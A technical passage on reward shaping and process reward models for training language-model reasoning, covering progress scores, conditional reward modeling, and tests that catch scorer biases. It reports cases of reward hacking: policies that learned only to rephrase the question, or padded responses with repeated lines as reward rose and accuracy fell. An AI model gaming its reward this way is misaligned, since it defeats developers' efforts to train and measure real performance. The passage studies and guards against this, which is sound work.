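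Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of bonus is safe in every task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes bonuses that an agent can collect again at every step, which can favor longer attempts or delay stopping. But the theorem covers only which policy is best, not how well a real training run finds it. Bahrpeyma cites Müller and Kudenko's finding that adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in theory, measurably improved shaping with neural networks.

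If the bonus and the algorithm use different discounts, training can again favor shorter or longer responses. Suppose the bonus uses γ = 0.95 but the algorithm adds up rewards without discounting. A restatement that leaves the value at 0.60 then earns 0.95 × 0.60 − 0.60 = −0.03, a small penalty for padding. If the potential is the logarithm of the value, it is negative, and the same restatement earns +0.03. *SHAPE* (2026) deliberately uses a discount that depends on length, and reports higher accuracy with far fewer tokens. A discount of this kind normally shortens responses but gives up the guarantee that the bonus won't change which policy is best.

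*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks in a workspace of files, deliberately keeps the final potential. An attempt earns 1 if it passes, plus λ times the progress of its final workspace (from 0 to 1). Two attempts that end with the same files get the same reward, however many steps they took. The progress term also helps when every attempt in a group fails, because it can give them different rewards, and GRPO provides no training signal when a group's rewards are identical.

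A passing attempt always earns more than a failing one, but a policy that passes only sometimes can still earn less on average than one that never passes. With λ = 0.5, a policy that passes 30% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.45 on average, while one that always stops at 95% progress earns 0.475.

### Scoring a step by its progress

Klassen's slides note that the best possible value of each state would make an ideal potential, because learning would then be easy. A value score estimates something similar for one particular policy. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore score a step by the change in the chance of success:

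progress of step *k* = chance of success after step *k* − chance of success before it

A raw value score mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. In one example from Setlur and colleagues, beam search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because it continues a promising response, and drops one that raises the chance by 0.20 from a weaker start. Scoring only by progress, the change in the chance of success, would ignore how promising the response already is, so they use both. In search and in reinforcement learning, they score a step by adding the policy's chance of success after the step to a constant times the step's progress.

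A second model, the *prover*, measures progress by trying to finish the solution from each point. Using the policy as its own prover would lead to the same training update as rewarding correct answers alone. The prover also mustn't be too weak or too strong. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20. If the prover gets four of the policy's attempts and needs only one to be correct, its chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, which makes the progress easier to see. With 32 attempts, its chance rises from 0.97 to nearly 1.00, and the progress almost disappears. In search, four attempts worked best for a policy with 2 billion parameters.

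Strong provers cause a worse failure when the raw value is the reward. A strong prover can solve the problem just as well after the policy restates the question, so the restatement gets a high score. Setlur and colleagues trained policies on such scores, and the policies learned only to rephrase the question. Scoring progress instead gives the restatement about zero, which removes the incentive.

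The experiments used Gemma policies with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete responses with an outcome reward model, but these methods differ in both search and scorer. Beam search needed about an eighth as much computation with progress scores as with raw value scores. In reinforcement learning with the two smaller policies, progress scores raised accuracy by over 7% more than outcome scores did and needed about a sixth as much training data.

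With perfect estimates, the progress scores of a finished response add up to 1 minus the prover's starting chance of success if the answer is right, and 0 minus that chance if it is wrong. The sum would therefore rank responses the same way an answer check does. Progress scores help in training because they credit individual steps, including good steps in responses that end up wrong.

The cancellation requires one value estimate per state, which the calculation uses once as "after" and once as "before". If a model predicts each step's progress directly, its errors can add up. If it overrates every restatement by 0.02, fifty restatements add 1.00 to a summed reward.

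*Stepwise Penalization* instead rewards a step only when the model's confidence reaches a new high. If confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.7, falls to 0.4 and returns to 0.7, the changes at each step are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.3, but the method's rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0. Both add up to 0.2. If the response had stopped at 0.4, the changes would add up to −0.1, while the rewards would still add up to 0.2. Rewarding only new highs therefore ignores late mistakes, and when confidence estimates are noisy, longer responses have more chances to reach a new high.

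### Step scores that multiply to a probability

Conditional reward modeling (CRM) keeps the product and changes how the scorer learns, so that the product estimates the probability that the whole response is correct. In Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), *Linking Process to Outcome*, a response goes wrong at the first step after which it can no longer reach the right answer. The scorer estimates *h*(*t*), the probability that this happens at step *t* if all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the response is still sound after *T* steps is then

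S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a step is log(1 − *h*(*t*)), and the rewards add up to log S(T).

If the estimates are accurate, a longer response scores lower only to the extent that it is more likely to be wrong. An inert step can't make the response wrong, so its *h* and its reward should both be 0. Small estimation errors still accumulate, as they do in any product.

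The training loss has three parts. For a response with the right answer, the first part pushes S(T), the product of the step scores, toward 1, which is the same as labeling each step correct. For a response with the wrong answer, the second part, which is new, pushes S(T) toward 0, and the third trains the scorer to locate the first wrong step. This third part is the same as training on step labels up to the first mistake, as Lightman and colleagues did.

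Making the step scores multiply to a probability is not enough if the scorer learns only from final answers. It must also learn to locate the error. Without the part of the loss that teaches this, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.0% when choosing among eight responses to 38.2% when choosing among 128. With the full loss, it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%.

CRM's gains in best-of-N selection are small. With 128 responses per problem, a CRM based on a small Qwen model reached 56.6% on MATH-500, compared with 55.8% for PQM, a scorer that learns to rank steps, and 54.6% for an ordinary PRM. With 8 responses, the ordinary PRM beat CRM, 54.2% to 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues ranked responses by the product for CRM but by the minimum for the other step scorers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the scorer and how much from the ranking rule.

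CRM's advantage is clearer in beam search. With 100 samples and a scorer based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CRM reached 64.1% on MATH-500, compared with 61.1% for the next best method, and 48.4% compared with 43.8% on a set of Chinese exam questions. With a Llama scorer, CRM and PQM performed about equally on MATH-500.

The differences are larger in reinforcement learning. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training, calculated from the individual scores.

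| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PRM scores | 36.9% |
| Logarithms of PRM scores | 35.3% |
| CRM without the logarithm, 1 − *h* | 36.8% |
| PURE, without correct-answer rewards | 42.2% |
| Correct answers only | 43.7% |
| CRM, log(1 − *h*) | 48.5% |
| CRM and correct answers | 49.7% |

Much of CRM's lead over correct-answer rewards comes from small competition sets such as AIME 2024, where 13.3 points equals four problems. On the three largest benchmarks, CRM averages 52.4% and correct-answer rewards average 50.9%. CRM's result is still impressive for a reward that never checks the answer during reinforcement learning.

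With plain PRM or PQM scores, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the policy filled its responses with repeated lines such as "Let's solve the first 9 terms". This didn't happen with CRM, whose rewards are never positive, so repeating a line can't raise the total. That doesn't explain why responses didn't become too short with CRM, as they did when Zhang and colleagues used the logarithms of PRM or PQM scores. CRM presumably gives lower scores to short, incomplete responses, but they don't test this. They also saw response length collapse with 1 − *h*, which is puzzling because that reward is positive and should favor more steps.

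Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential, but the guarantee of Ng and colleagues offers little protection. The final potential is log S(T) rather than zero, and without a reward for correct answers there is no original objective to preserve. The policy learns to maximize the scorer's estimate, so it can exploit any response that the scorer scores too highly.

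### Six tests before training

No correction removes the need to check the actual scorer and policy. Most of the following tests need only a few hundred problems with several saved responses each.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Add an inert step | Payment for padding | Kinds of padding that nobody thought to try |
| Delete a needed step | Payment for skipping reasoning | Whether the policy would learn to skip it |
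| Split a step with a line break | Dependence on layout | Wordiness within a step |
| Compare responses of equal length | Length passing for quality | Biases unrelated to length |
| Re-rank one pool under several rules | The rule's effect on the selected text | Scorer biases that affect every rule |
| Track length by round | Actual drift in the policy | The cause of the drift |

For the inert step, it is better to use restatements from several templates than from just one, and to place them early, in the middle and after the answer. Shihab and colleagues distinguish score inflation from lost sensitivity to correctness, and a team should record both. For example, reordering steps reduced the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness by 0.152, a loss that a count of inflated scores wouldn't show.

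When the team deletes steps, it similarly has to separate needed steps from dispensable ones, as Zheng's experiments do, because deleting a restatement can change the selection without damaging the argument. Zheng also cautions that a pipeline passing this test is not necessarily more accurate.

Splitting one step into two is the easiest test to interpret, because the words don't change and any change in the score is an artifact. Teams should also test merging two steps, since a policy may learn to do either. If the rewards telescope, the total should stay the same unless adding or removing a line break changes the final value.

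The equal-length test measures how often a right response scores higher than a wrong response to the same problem. If this happens in 80% of all pairs but only 60% of pairs with equal numbers of steps, part of the scorer's apparent skill came from favoring certain lengths. The pairs should also be matched by token count, because scorers can give long steps higher scores, as the *CoLD* experiments found. The test leaves out problems whose right and wrong responses never have the same length, and those may be the ones where length matters most.

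A re-ranking test should record the length of the winning responses as well as their accuracy. Suppose a problem's correct responses average 8 steps, and the winners under one rule average 8.6. If each round of training copies the winners and nothing else changes, responses would grow by about 0.6 steps per round, or 1.8 steps over three rounds. A rule whose winners average 8 steps would add none, even if its winners were equally accurate.

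Tracking needs at least a small pilot round that uses the same problems and sampling settings each time. A useful control is a second policy trained on randomly chosen correct responses from the same pools. If both policies' responses get longer by the same amount, the selection rule isn't the cause. It also helps to record the shares of repeated phrases and one-step responses, since average length can look normal while some responses grow and others shrink.

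### Reading one result

Suppose a team tests a four-step response whose steps score 0.95, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. It inserts a restatement after the first step and has the PRM score the response again. The first step still scores 0.95, the restatement scores 0.97, and the last three steps rise to 0.84, 0.88 and 0.92.

| Rule | Original | Restatement added, other scores unchanged | All steps rescored |
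|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.50 | 4.47 | 4.56 |
| Mean | 0.875 | 0.894 | 0.912 |
| Product | 0.581 | 0.564 | 0.627 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The middle column shows the effect of the rule alone, and the change from there to the last column shows the effect of the scorer. Nearly all of the sum's increase comes from the rule. The mean rises by 0.037, about half from the rule and half from higher scores for the later steps. Adding a step can't raise the product or the minimum if the other scores stay fixed, so their increase here must come from the scorer.

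Replacing the mean with the product would therefore not solve this team's problem. The scorer seems to give the same reasoning higher scores after a restatement, and every aggregation rule carries some of that increase into the response's overall score. One response could be a fluke, so the team should first repeat the test on several hundred responses and look at the average change. If scores still rise, the team could retrain the scorer on examples with inert steps or remove restatements before scoring.

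Whether a rise of 0.037 matters depends on how close the best responses' means are. If the top two responses to a problem usually differ by 0.01, one restatement could often decide which one enters the training set. If they usually differ by 0.10, a single restatement would rarely matter, though a policy in reinforcement learning could still gain by adding more. The test also covers only the policy's current responses, and training can expose weaknesses in a scorer that ordinary text doesn't reveal, as in the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues. The team should therefore repeat the tests on new responses after each round of training.
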